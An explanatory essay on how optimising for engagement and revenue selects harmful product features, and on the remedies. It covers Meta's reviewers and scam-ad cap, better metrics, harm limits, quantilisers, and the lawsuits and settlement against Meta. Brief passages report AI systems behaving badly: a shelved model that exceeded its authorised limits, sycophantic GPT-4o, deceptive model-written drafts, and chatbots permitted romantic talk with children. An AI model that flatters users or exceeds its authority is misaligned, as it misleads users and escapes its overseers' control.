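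The complaint also describes reviewers who lacked the staff to act on their findings. In August 2021, Clegg asked Zuckerberg for more people to work on well-being, arguing that it was understaffed and fragmented. He followed up in November with a smaller request, and Susan Li, a finance executive, replied that staffing was too constrained. Another executive wrote that Meta's "biggest gap is getting this research into product roadmaps". The state selected these emails too, and companies turn down many reasonable requests for staff.

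### Chatbot rules that reviewers approved

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that set out acceptable behaviour for the company's chatbots. The rules allowed chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

No published test shows that such conversations increased engagement, so the commercial motive is less certain than it is for ChatGPT and the filters. But Reuters separately reported that Zuckerberg had complained to managers that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. A spokesman called the examples erroneous and inconsistent with the company's policies.

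Given that reply, the reviewers may have overlooked a few examples in a document of more than 200 pages, or they may have read them and found them acceptable. The job titles of the people who signed off are not enough to tell which happened. More careful reading would catch overlooked examples, but it would not help if the reviewers had found them acceptable, because they would approve the same rules again.

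### A revenue limit on removing scams

Meta's handling of fraudulent advertising differs from these cases because staff already knew that the ads were harmful. In November 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had projected in internal documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from ads for scams and banned goods. Meta banned an advertiser only when its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud. It charged other suspicious advertisers higher prices to discourage them, but this also earned money from those who stayed.

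In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost Meta more than 0.15% of total revenue, or about $135 million, according to the documents. That is roughly 1.7% of the $8 billion Meta would have earned from such ads in six months, if the projection of $16 billion a year was right and the revenue continued at the same rate.

Meta disputed both numbers. Its spokesman called the 10% estimate rough and too broad because it included many legitimate ads, and said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. He also said user reports of scam ads had fallen by more than half over the previous 18 months. If the true revenue from scams was only a tenth of the estimate, the same $135 million would have covered about 17% of it. That would have made the limit much less restrictive, but reviewers who kept to it would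 still have had to leave most of the fraudulent revenue alone.

The US Virgin Islands sued Meta the following month. The complaint by the Virgin Islands Department of Justice (2025) cites another internal document, from 2023, which estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week about fraudsters who had messaged them. According to the complaint, Meta ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of these reports. The reports concerned messages, so the revenue limit on advertising does not explain the figure. A review team can also fail because it doesn't deal with the complaints it receives.

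### Automating the reviews

In May 2025, NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews that assess a product's risks to privacy and society. Product teams had needed approval from human reviewers. Under the new process, they would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Some current and former employees worried that products would launch faster with less scrutiny.

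Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human experts for new and complex problems. The documents NPR had seen indicated that the company was also considering automation for sensitive areas, including risks to young people. In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation because automated checks had replaced much of the manual work.

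None of this shows that a harmful product got through as a result. Automated checks can be more consistent than people when a rule is clear, such as one that requires a privacy notice. The questionnaire is the weak point, because the people who fill it in want to launch the product and may not have noticed its problems. Whoever wrote the notification "Your friends are ahead of you" would probably not have reported it as misleading. If the system then classes the notification as low-risk, no human reviewer will see it.

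### What would have helped

OpenAI failed partly because it had no test for sycophancy, so the harm mostly didn't show up in its formal results. A better test can fix that, and OpenAI promised one. If Meta's reviewers knowingly approved the chatbot rules, Meta needed reviewers with different standards, or outsiders to check the reviewers' decisions.

Managers overruled reviewers on the filters and like counts. The GPT-4o launch is partly a similar case, since some testers had doubts. More research would have strengthened the reviewers' arguments, but Daisy suggests that a company can reject a well-supported recommendation if adopting it would be expensive. These reviewers needed the authority to stop a launch. With the scam ads, revenue limited the review itself. Even with good detectors and full authority over individual advertisers, the vetting team would have had to stop once its decisions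 lost the company too much revenue.

### Releases that companies stopped

Reviewers sometimes win. Around 2020, OpenAI's safety and policy staff became worried about Replika, an app that used the company's technology to create chatbot friends. Many users had fallen in love with their companions, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Some OpenAI employees considered this too risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. The two companies eventually parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. OpenAI did not yet have ChatGPT, so it was giving up one customer's business rather than a popular feature of its own. In October 2025 it announced plans to lift the ban for adult users of ChatGPT.

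Facebook's staff also eventually got the company to cut the weight on "angry" reactions to zero. The Washington Post reported that users then saw less misinformation and were no less active. The reviewers were right in this case, but the change came about three years after employees first raised concerns. The case also doesn't show what Facebook would have done if activity had fallen.

The most prominent recent examples involve security and alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. The same month, ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg said Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns. He was arguing at the time that the industry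 did not need a general slowdown, so he had a reason to emphasise Meta's caution.

Both companies gave up or postponed revenue, which shows that internal objections can stop even a major product. But neither case involved a feature that reviewers thought was too engaging. A model that exceeds its authority can cause sudden damage that its developer must answer for. Flattery pleases customers, and any harm it causes is slower and harder to trace, so managers may find that harm easier to ignore.

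These cases can't show how often reviewers fail. Suppose reviewers at one company object to 100 features in a year and managers drop 90 of them before launch. If two of the ten that launch lead to lawsuits, the public learns of only two objections, both overruled, even though managers accepted 90 of the 100. The public would see the same two cases if reviewers had objected to only ten features and managers had overruled them every time.

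Other gaps bias the record in different directions. An objection rarely reaches a court if managers overrule it and no harm follows, and companies can choose which cancelled launches to announce. Calculating a failure rate would require a complete list of reviewers' objections, what managers decided about each, and what happened to users afterwards.

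## Do constraints on the optimiser prevent the drift?

A reviewer has to persuade the company to reject each harmful feature, often after a test has shown that the feature is profitable. A company can instead constrain the optimiser so that it selects fewer harmful options, by using a better metric, setting an explicit limit on harm, or optimising less hard.

### Ad blindness and other slow effects

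Google's advertising experiments are an early and influential case of a company improving its metric. A search page with more ads earns more at first, but people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them, which is known as ad blindness. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) explains how Google measured this effect.

The researchers had to separate what users learned from the immediate effect of the extra ads. They showed one group the changed page, typically for about three months, and another group the normal page. Then both groups saw the same page, so any remaining difference in clicks came from what the first group had learned. To track this learning as it happened, they also showed the changed page to a new random sample of users each day. The difference in click rate between that day's sample and the first group measured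 how much the first group had learned so far.

The quality of the ads users had seen changed how willing they were to click on ads. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and Hohnhold and colleagues report that this was good for both users and the business. Google had already changed its ad auction in 2011 so that its proxy objective included the long-term effect of showing each ad.

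Each study took months, so the researchers had very few data points for predicting the effect of the next change. Their models worked for changes to the number and ranking of ads, but the researchers found it much harder to predict the effects of changes to the page's design, and most deceptive designs are changes of this kind.

Facebook's experiment with fewer notifications succeeded partly because its analysts didn't trust the early result. *Analytics at Meta* (2023) quotes them as saying they had a hunch that more satisfied users would eventually use the product more, so they kept the test running for a year. They suggest choosing notifications by the survey rating a model predicts for each one. Instagram later switched from choosing notifications by the likelihood of a click to choosing them by how much extra activity each one would cause. Meta (2022) reports that this substantially reduced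 the number sent without reducing engagement. Neither account gives figures, and both come from the company.

### Quality ratings and surveys

A platform can also add other signals to its ranking formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with 18 participants, including people from seven large platforms. It reports strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back, and that adding quality ratings and surveys can increase retention further. For example, when YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time had fallen by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

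Quality ratings help because the posts that spread furthest are often worse than average. In an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, users were more likely to call a post "bad for the world" if it was in the top 1% or 2% for reach.

Five of the seven platforms already used models that predict how a user would answer a survey question about a post. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers. If both follow a normal distribution, choosing the 1% of posts with the highest predicted answers raises the average real answer by about 0.5 standard deviations, compared with 2.7 if the predictions were perfect. Weak predictions can still be useful. In a 15-day test, Facebook added predicted answers to "Is this post worth your time?" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%.

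Survey results depend heavily on how the question is worded. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar, so most answers are favourable and the survey hardly distinguishes a good post from an excellent one. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a demotion it already wanted. A survey chosen this way is not an independent check on the company's judgement.

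Survey questions about users' lives are even harder to use, because ranking changes typically move measures such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A test would need about 157,000 survey answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.01 standard deviations. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people in 2018 and found that its "meaningful social interactions" ranking had made no difference to general well-being.

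### Why a better metric closes only one gap

Long-run metrics discourage a harmful feature only if the harm eventually reduces the company's revenue. Google lost revenue when users learned to ignore ads, so measuring over a longer period gave it a reason to show fewer of them. StubHub would have had no such reason to show its fees upfront, even after a longer test, because hiding them did not drive buyers away.

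Surveys can detect some harms that users tolerate, but the company decides how much the answers count. If it chooses the weight that maximises retention, survey answers affect the ranking only to the extent that they predict retention. To reduce these harms, the company has to give the survey more weight than that and accept lower retention. Some companies do give up engagement for reasons other than retention, and Cunningham and colleagues mention advertisers, regulators, app stores, the press and ethics.

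### Setting a limit on harm

A company can make that choice explicit. Let M(x) be the metric for option x, such as sales, and H(x) its measured harm. The optimiser's task is then to

maximise M(x), subject to H(x) ≤ L

where L is the most harm the company will accept. Alternatively, the company can charge the optimiser a price λ for each unit of harm and have it

maximise M(x) − λH(x)

A penalty on harm and a limit on harm are closely related. If an option wins under the penalty, no option with a higher M does the same or less harm, because that option would have beaten it. The winner is therefore also the best option within a limit set at its own level of harm.

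The reverse does not always hold. Suppose three pages earn 10, 12 and 20, with harms of 0, 4 and 10. A harm limit of 5 selects the middle page, but no penalty of λ per unit of harm does: the third page wins if λ is below 1, and the first wins if λ is above 1. More importantly, high enough earnings can outweigh a penalty. With λ = 2, a new page that earned 60 and did 20 units of harm would beat all three, whereas the limit would exclude it.

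In A/B testing, a limit of this kind is a guardrail metric, a second measure that must not worsen by more than a set amount. Guardrails can let harm accumulate if a team blocks a launch only when the measure worsens by a statistically significant amount. Suppose 1% of users complain. With 10,000 people in each group, the test would detect a rise to 1.2% only about a quarter of the time. Five launches that each raised complaints by a fifth would take the rate to 2.5%, and each would have a good chance of passing. The team could instead require evidence that the rise is below the limit, and every few months compare current users with a group who have had none of the recent changes, though both precautions slow down launches.

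A company may also do better to limit harm to the most affected users than to limit average harm. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on changing YouTube's recommendations to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it.

### Harm that moves

A limit works only on the harm it measures. Suppose the language app tests three notifications and asks recipients only whether the message misled them. A limit based on their answers could still allow a message that made them feel guilty.

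| Notification | People who return | Misled (measured) | Made to feel guilty (not measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your friends are ahead of you" | 12% | 5% | 1% |
| "You are letting your teacher down" | 11% | 0% | 7% |
| "Time for today's lesson" | 8% | 0% | 1% |

Without a limit, the optimiser selects the first message. If the company allows at most 2% of recipients to be misled, the optimiser selects the second, and the share of people harmed rises from 6% to 7% (assuming that nobody is both misled and made to feel guilty). A large enough penalty for misleading people has the same effect, and raising it further never helps, because the second and third messages mislead nobody. If somebody thought to measure guilt, the company could limit that too, and the optimiser would then select the third message, but the app would lose more than a quarter of its return visits.

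Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues (2024), in *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics*, show that a penalty can fail even when it measures the right harm. In their model, a platform never recommends harmful items, but a user who ignores its recommendations may find them elsewhere. Let c be the probability that the user clicks on a recommendation, and r the probability that a choice made elsewhere is harmful. The probability of harm is (1 − c)r, so the platform maximises

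c − λ(1 − c)r = (1 + λr)c − λr

If the user's tastes never change, r is fixed, and whatever raises c raises the whole expression. The platform therefore makes the same recommendations as it would without the penalty, however large λ is.

The penalty starts to matter when people's tastes shift towards what they have watched, because recommendations then affect r as well. Chee and colleagues tested this with real film ratings and simulated reactions, counting a film as harmful if IMDb's parental guide rated it "severe" for something such as violence. For science fiction, a system that anticipated changing tastes led to a harmful choice 3.7% of the time, compared with 5.4% for one that treated tastes as fixed, and it got more clicks (81% against 75%). For fantasy, a simpler system that kept updating its estimate of people's tastes, without anticipating its own influence on them, led to harmful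 choices as often as the one that anticipated changes and got slightly more clicks. They prove that this simpler approach can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case.

The result that the penalty changes nothing depends on harmful items being available only outside the platform. If a platform's own feed contains harmful posts, a penalty can lower their ranking directly.

### Reranking real feeds

Two field experiments did this on live platforms. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) used a browser extension to change X users' feeds during the 2024 US presidential campaign. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the ten-day study of 1,256 people in detail. A language model scored political posts for eight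 attitudes, such as hostility to the other party and support for partisan violence. For a week, the extension moved any post that expressed at least four of these attitudes far down the feeds of one group.

These people saw 91% fewer such posts than a comparison group. Afterwards they felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Another group, which saw more of these posts, felt 2.5 degrees colder than its own comparison group. People who saw fewer of the posts were also less angry and sad while scrolling, but this difference had disappeared by the final survey.

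Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in time spent, posting, likes or reposts, but people with the gentler feed liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the comparison group. The experiment was too small to rule out chance, but if this drop of about a sixth were real, a platform would care about it. The lack of a significant change is therefore only weak evidence that reranking doesn't reduce engagement.

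*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, Reddit and X over six months. One ranking promoted posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and a second did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. The other three added or substituted content, such as news from reliable sources.

On average, the five rankings reduced an index of hostility between the parties by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit but rose by 0.32 minutes on X, and the team does not know why the platforms differed.

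The rankings that reduced polarisation also made users' reported experiences slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, according to the team's summary, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*. The team suggests this may be because it had not refined the rankings with users, or because news about political opponents is dispiriting. The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

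Stray and colleagues expect larger benefits if a platform adopted such a ranking, because it would cover phones and give creators a reason to write less divisive posts. But creators could also learn to write divisive posts that the classifier misses, and neither experiment could test this. The experiments show that limiting one kind of content can have a measurable benefit without greatly reducing use.

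### Optimising less hard

Limits and penalties need a measure of harm, but a company can avoid needing one by changing how the optimiser searches. A simple example is Besbes and colleagues' policy of reserving a slot for a niche item, which improves what users get without the company having to measure how much they value it.

Early stopping means ending the search before it reaches the most extreme scores. Suppose that options are independent, scores are normally distributed, 5% of options are harmful, and the harmful options' scores have a 50% larger spread. The size of the search then has the following effect, with scores in standard deviations above the average harmless option.

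| Options compared | Chance that the winner is harmful | Average score of the best harmless option |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0 |
| 10 | 9% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 23% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 55% | 3.2 |

Going from 100 options to 1,000 raises the best harmless score by less than a third but more than doubles the chance of a harmful winner. However, it is hard to know when to stop optimising. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's content feed, the proxy keeps rising after the true value has peaked, so someone has to check the true value from time to time, even if measuring it continuously is impractical.

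Another approach is to penalise the optimiser for departing from a trusted baseline, as Meta did when it trained AdLlama. The usual penalty is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the options' new probabilities differ from their baseline ones. Under this penalty, the optimiser does best by multiplying each option's baseline probability by e^(s/β), where s is the option's score, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. If every harmful option scores one point more than every harmless one, the unethical odds ratio is e^(1/β). A harmful share of 5% then rises to about 13% with β = 1 and to 51% with β = 1/3.

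This penalty gives little protection against a rare option with an enormous score. Suppose the baseline chooses a disastrous option once in a million times, but that option scores 100 while everything else scores about 0. With β = 1, the optimiser multiplies the option's probability by e^100 before rescaling all the probabilities to sum to 1, so it chooses that option almost every time.

### Quantilisation

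In 2016, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor proposed a method that rules this out, called a quantiliser. It ranks the baseline's options by score, keeps the highest-scoring fraction q and picks one of those at random. With 1,000 equally likely drafts and q = 0.1, it picks at random from the top 100.

The guarantee follows from how the probabilities change. Suppose the baseline chooses option x with probability b(x). After the quantiliser discards everything outside the best fraction q, it divides the remaining probabilities by q so that they add up to 1. No option's probability can therefore exceed b(x)/q. If h(x) is the harm from x and is never negative, then

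expected harm ≤ sum of h(x)b(x)/q = (1/q) × the baseline's expected harm

The bound holds for any kind of harm, measured or not. If 5% of the baseline's options are harmful and q = 0.1, at most half of the picks are harmful. The share reaches half if every harmful option is in the top tenth. A disastrous option that the baseline chose once in a million times would be picked at most once in 100,000.

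The constraint lowers the score of the picks. The table shows their average score, in standard deviations above the baseline's average, assuming the baseline's scores are normally distributed.

| q | Average score | Largest possible harmful share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the baseline itself) | 0 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 1.27 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 50% |
| 0.05 | 2.06 | 100% |

The true share is often much lower than the bound. In the example with normally distributed scores and a 50% larger spread among harmful options, about 10% of the top tenth are harmful, compared with 55% of the winners of a full search through 1,000 options. With the Pareto distribution from the earlier example (v = 7), about 47% of the top tenth are harmful, the same share as among the winners of an unlimited search. In this second case, the company would lose performance and gain almost no safety unless it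 chose a larger q.

The guarantee also depends on the baseline. If a language model writes the drafts and more than half of them are deceptive, as in Chen and colleagues' study of shopping components, the bound is useless even at q = 0.5. If each round's winners become the next round's baseline, as in repeated A/B tests, the bound grows every round. Five rounds at q = 0.5 would allow up to 32 times the original harm, so the company would have to return to the original baseline each round.

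Managers may also find it hard to justify a quantiliser to shareholders, because it chooses at random from the top half of the options and so usually passes over the highest-scoring one. Weaker optimisation can reduce harms that a company has no financial reason to avoid, but only if the company is willing to earn less.

### Limits compared with review

Automatic limits work much faster than human reviewers. Piccardi and colleagues' extension, run from outside the platform, added only about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. A limit can also apply to every post, whereas reviewers see only a sample. But reviewers can object to a guilt-inducing notification that no metric covers. Platforms often combine the two. According to Cunningham and colleagues, LinkedIn uses user reports to decide which posts its limited number of reviewers should see first.

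Combining a quantiliser with human review can work better than using either alone. If 5% of the available options are harmful, a quantiliser with q = 0.5 sends reviewers a set that is at most 10% harmful. Reviewers who reject 80% of the harmful options and 5% of the harmless ones would reduce the harmful share to about 2%. Without the quantiliser, the same reviewers reduced it only from 47% to 16%.

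Limits share a weakness with review because the company controls both. Facebook could switch off some of its quality rules for a random group of users to measure the rules' effect. Users have little influence, since on most platforms only a few per cent ever use the ranking controls. A company can also use a guardrail to protect revenue from its safety staff. If Reuters read the documents correctly, the 0.15% cap on what Meta's scam-ad team could cost the company worked this way. A limit is more likely to stay in place through a bad quarter if the people responsible for growth can't remove it on their own, because a safety team has to agree or a court has ordered it.

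## Can courts and regulators make companies accept limits?

Courts and regulators can pressure a company by forbidding a harmful option or making it expensive. Making it expensive doesn't always deter the company. Suppose a confusing cancellation page would earn a company an extra $50 million a year for six years, or $300 million in all. If there is a 40% chance that a court will later make the company pay $500 million, the expected cost is $200 million, so the company still expects to profit from the page. The expected cost exceeds the page's earnings if the chance rises to 70%, which makes it $350 million.

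A long delay can reverse that again. If the company discounts future money at 8% a year and pays after ten years, the $350 million is worth about $162 million today, compared with $231 million for the six years of earnings. Amazon's settlement over Prime came after a delay nearly this long.

Even a large, prompt penalty does not change what an optimiser selects unless the company subtracts the expected penalty from the page's score or removes the page from the options.

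Liability is still the only remedy that directly targets the incentive gap. If StubHub's profitable hidden fees had reliably led to a large fine, the company would have had its own reason to stop hiding them. The remaining problem would have been measurement, which better metrics and reviewers can address. Liability works only for harms that a court or regulator recognises and can trace to the company.

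### The first verdicts

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first of thousands of American lawsuits that accuse social media companies of designing addictive products. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman, said she became addicted as a child and that this worsened her mental health. The jury found that Meta and YouTube's negligence was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Meta's share was 70%, or $4.2 million, equal to about eleven minutes of its 2025 revenue of $201 billion.

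Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Meta filed a notice of appeal in July, and YouTube said it planned to appeal too.

The verdict matters mainly as a guide to what the other cases might cost. If Meta lost a thousand of them on the same terms, it would owe $4.2 billion, or about 2% of a year's revenue. But later cases have added little information about the cost, because the next two teenagers whose cases were due for trial settled or dropped their claims, and the first school district settled with all the companies.

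A second Los Angeles trial began in late October with two teenage plaintiffs, who blamed features such as autoplay and endless scroll for their compulsive habits. TikTok, YouTube and Meta settled with both teenagers, leaving Snap, the owner of Snapchat, as the only defendant. Snap settled as well on 2 November, after jury selection had begun, according to CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial*. There was therefore no verdict. The terms are confidential, according to The News International's *Snap settles with teens in high-stakes trial over social media addiction*, so outsiders can't tell what Snap paid or whether it agreed to change anything.

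The day before the first Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for what Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) describes as "enabling child exploitation" on its platforms. A judge in that case later ordered changes to the product too. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty after a jury found that Meta had misled Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. Meta plans to appeal, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial*. If the penalty survives, it will cost Meta about 12% of its 2025 revenue. But the penalty is for misleading statements, so Meta could avoid another one by changing what it tells users, without changing its feeds.

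### What Meta agreed to pay

The largest case about product design, the states' case against Meta, went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later Meta agreed to settle with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, without admitting wrongdoing. The judge approved the agreement, which took effect on 27 August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*.

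Published totals for the Meta settlement range from $16.7 billion to $18 billion. The Alabama Attorney General gives $17.1 billion, which the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) rounds to "up to $17 billion". Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) gives about $18 billion, but counts 52 attorneys general where California counts 51. The extra one is probably Texas, which is missing from California's list but will receive more than $1 billion, according to Leong's *Meta To Mute Notifications During School Hours* (2026). The $16.7 billion figure is about $0.4 billion below Alabama's. It may leave out money paid outside the states' shares, since Leong's figure for those shares, $17.6 billion, is also about $0.4 billion below Meta's total.

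Spread over ten years, $18 billion is $1.8 billion a year, or 0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) puts the total cost at about three months' profit.

Meta is certain to pay only about $12.7 billion. It will pay the other $5.3 billion only if YouTube and TikTok adopt a one-hour daily limit, a night-time block and age checks, and make matching payments. Meta has publicly urged them to join, although it would then have to pay more. It argues that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". This also gives Meta a commercial reason to want rivals under the same rules, because a company that is alone in limiting use can lose customers to its rivals.

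The payment itself gives Meta little reason to change its product, because the amount doesn't depend on how long teenagers use Instagram next year. Any deterrent comes from the prospect of further lawsuits. The changes that Meta has to make constrain it more directly.

### What Meta agreed to change

The main terms for users under 18, as Meta and the California Attorney General describe them, are:

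| Feature | Terms |
|---|---|
| Daily use | Two hours across Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent lifts the limit |
| Night-time use | No access from midnight to 6am, unless a parent lifts the block |
| Notifications | Off by default from 8am to 3pm in term time and from 10pm to 7am |
| Reminders | A prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use, and at 60 and 90 minutes in a day |
| Likes | No visible counts on posts |
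| Filters | No cosmetic-surgery or extreme make-up filters |
| Personalised feed | On, but the teenager can switch it off or a parent can require this |
| Autoplay | On, but the teenager can switch it off or a parent can require this |

Direct messages are exempt from the daily limit and the night-time block, and alerts about them still arrive during school hours. California describes the rule on likes as a ban, while Meta says it will hide like counts "by default", so the two may disagree about whether a teenager can choose to show them again.

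If other platforms adopted similar terms, the daily limit would become 60 minutes on each platform, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Announces Landmark Settlement with Meta to Protect Kids*. Someone who used only Instagram would lose an hour, but someone who divided their time equally between Instagram and Facebook could still spend two hours a day on them.

The changes to personalised feeds and autoplay may do little because someone has to choose them. Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University told Jackson it was unfortunate that the alternative feed was optional, since few users change their settings. Meta's test of hidden like counts supports her point about settings. She would also have preferred a feed that users could customise by topic, because people tend to dislike chronological feeds.

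An independent auditor will have access to Meta's information, report regularly and be able to take concerns to the states. According to Oregon, the auditor and the states will check both whether Meta has made the changes and whether they work as intended. The auditor will therefore have some of the independence that Meta's own reviewers lacked. But the audits last five years, according to the privacy group EPIC, while most of the terms last ten.

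Some of the terms set numerical targets, which are themselves proxies. For example, Meta must respond to 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. It could meet that target by rejecting reports quickly, so the auditor would need to check the decisions as well as the response times. The agreement also sets goals for limiting how often the age checks mistake minors for adults. Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who testified for the states, welcomed this part because it includes measurement and independent testing, according to The Korea Times' *Time limits, midnight cutoff* (2026). But a stricter check that catches more minors will usually also misclassify more adults, who may then have to prove their age.

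Settling also limited what the public could learn from the trial. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that she would have preferred the trial to continue so that people could hear more about what Meta knew. Much of the evidence about overruled reviewers comes from such lawsuits.

### European and state rules

Regulators can also act before anyone wins a lawsuit. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their designs create. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, which for Meta in 2025 would have been about $12 billion.

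The clearest result so far concerns TikTok Lite, an app that gave users points for watching videos, which they could exchange for rewards such as gift cards. The Commission opened a case in April 2024, and by August TikTok had made a legally binding commitment to withdraw the rewards programme from the EU and not bring it back. That took under four months, whereas the American states sued Meta in 2023 and settled in 2026. However, TikTok Lite was new and small, so TikTok gave up much less than it would by changing its main feed.

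The Commission has moved more slowly on central features. In May 2024 it opened proceedings against Meta that covered addictive design. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scroll, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the law, and suggested that TikTok might have to change its basic design. TikTok can contest the finding or offer changes before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission also scheduled a proposal for a Digital Fairness Act for the last quarter of 2026. The act is meant to cover deceptive and addictive design, but the European Parliament and the member states would have to agree on it, so it can't constrain companies for some time.

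California passed a law in 2024 that restricts personalised "addictive feeds" for minors unless a parent consents. A federal appeals court let most of it stand in September 2025 but blocked the rule on like counts. The law's requirement to check users' ages starts in January 2027. New York passed a similar law in 2024, but it takes effect only 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. The attorney general published draft rules in September 2025.

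Both states also regulate companion chatbots, New York since November 2025 and California since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must remind people that they are talking to a machine. California also requires operators to remind known minors at least every three hours to take a break, and lets injured users sue. An early draft of California's law would also have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from encouraging more engagement. Legislators removed that provision, which was the part aimed at the optimiser's goal. The final law could still allow a chatbot to make an adult feel guilty for saying goodbye.

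### Is a feed's design a form of speech?

Section 230, a 1996 American law, generally protects websites from liability for what their users post. The plaintiffs avoided it by suing over design, and the Los Angeles judge accepted that their claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues".

Mike Masnick argues in Techdirt that this distinction is false. He says nobody would be addicted to an Instagram with the same endless scroll and recommendations if every video showed paint drying, so the harm comes from the content. He also argues that if courts treat every choice about how to present posts as product design, Section 230 will protect almost nothing, and small websites will suffer along with Meta.

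The paint example shows that harm requires compelling content, but design could still add to that harm. An A/B test could measure how much longer people watch the same videos with autoplay on. The paint argument is stronger for recommendation systems, because their design consists largely of choosing which posts to show.

Higher courts have not yet settled the question. In August 2026 a federal appeals court dismissed Meta's Section 230 appeal and refused to stop the states' trial, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order* (2026). The settlement then ended the case before there was a verdict to appeal.

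The First Amendment, which protects speech from government restriction, raises a separate problem. Critics quoted by Jackson say the states used an agreement to obtain changes that courts would have struck down if a law had required them. For example, Meta has agreed to a rule on like counts similar to the one that the appeals court blocked in California. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thinks that even users affected by the settlement may have no way to challenge it. She also expects the age checks to increase data collection about everyone, and worries that limits on sexual content could lead to censorship of material about LGBTQ+ identity or reproductive health.

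### What a verdict can establish about cause

Meta responded to the Los Angeles verdict by saying that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app", but the jury had to answer a narrower question about one woman. A lawsuit can reveal severe harm that doesn't show up in averages. But nobody can observe how the woman would have fared without Instagram, so one jury's answer is weak evidence about other users. A company that expects juries to blame it for harm it didn't cause may also remove features that most people benefit from.

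### Fixed rules and a moving optimiser

Béjar's main criticism of the settlement is that it "allows Meta to define harm". He compares the daily limit to rationing alcohol or cigarettes to two hours, and wants Meta to deal with the effect of its recommendations. The limit doesn't change the ranking formula, so Meta can still choose the posts that best hold a teenager's attention during the permitted time. It can also show more advertisements in that time, or build more features into direct messages, where the limit doesn't apply.

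A cap has one advantage over a guardrail on average use, which is that it targets the heaviest users. Suppose three teenagers spend 40, 90 and 240 minutes a day on Instagram. A 120-minute daily cap affects only the third, who loses 120 minutes. But if she spends 90 of the lost minutes on an app with no limit, her total use falls by only 30 minutes.

Nobody has yet published measurements of the effects of Meta's new limits. The company has six months to introduce the daily cap, so it is due around the end of February 2027.

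In the closest large study of an earlier limit, David Zendle and colleagues (2023) examined China's 2019 rule restricting under-18s to 90 minutes of online games on most days. They analysed more than seven billion hours of play and found no credible evidence that heavy gaming became less common afterwards. Their data didn't record players' ages, so changes in adults' play could have hidden a fall among minors, and the companies in the sample may not have enforced the rule well.

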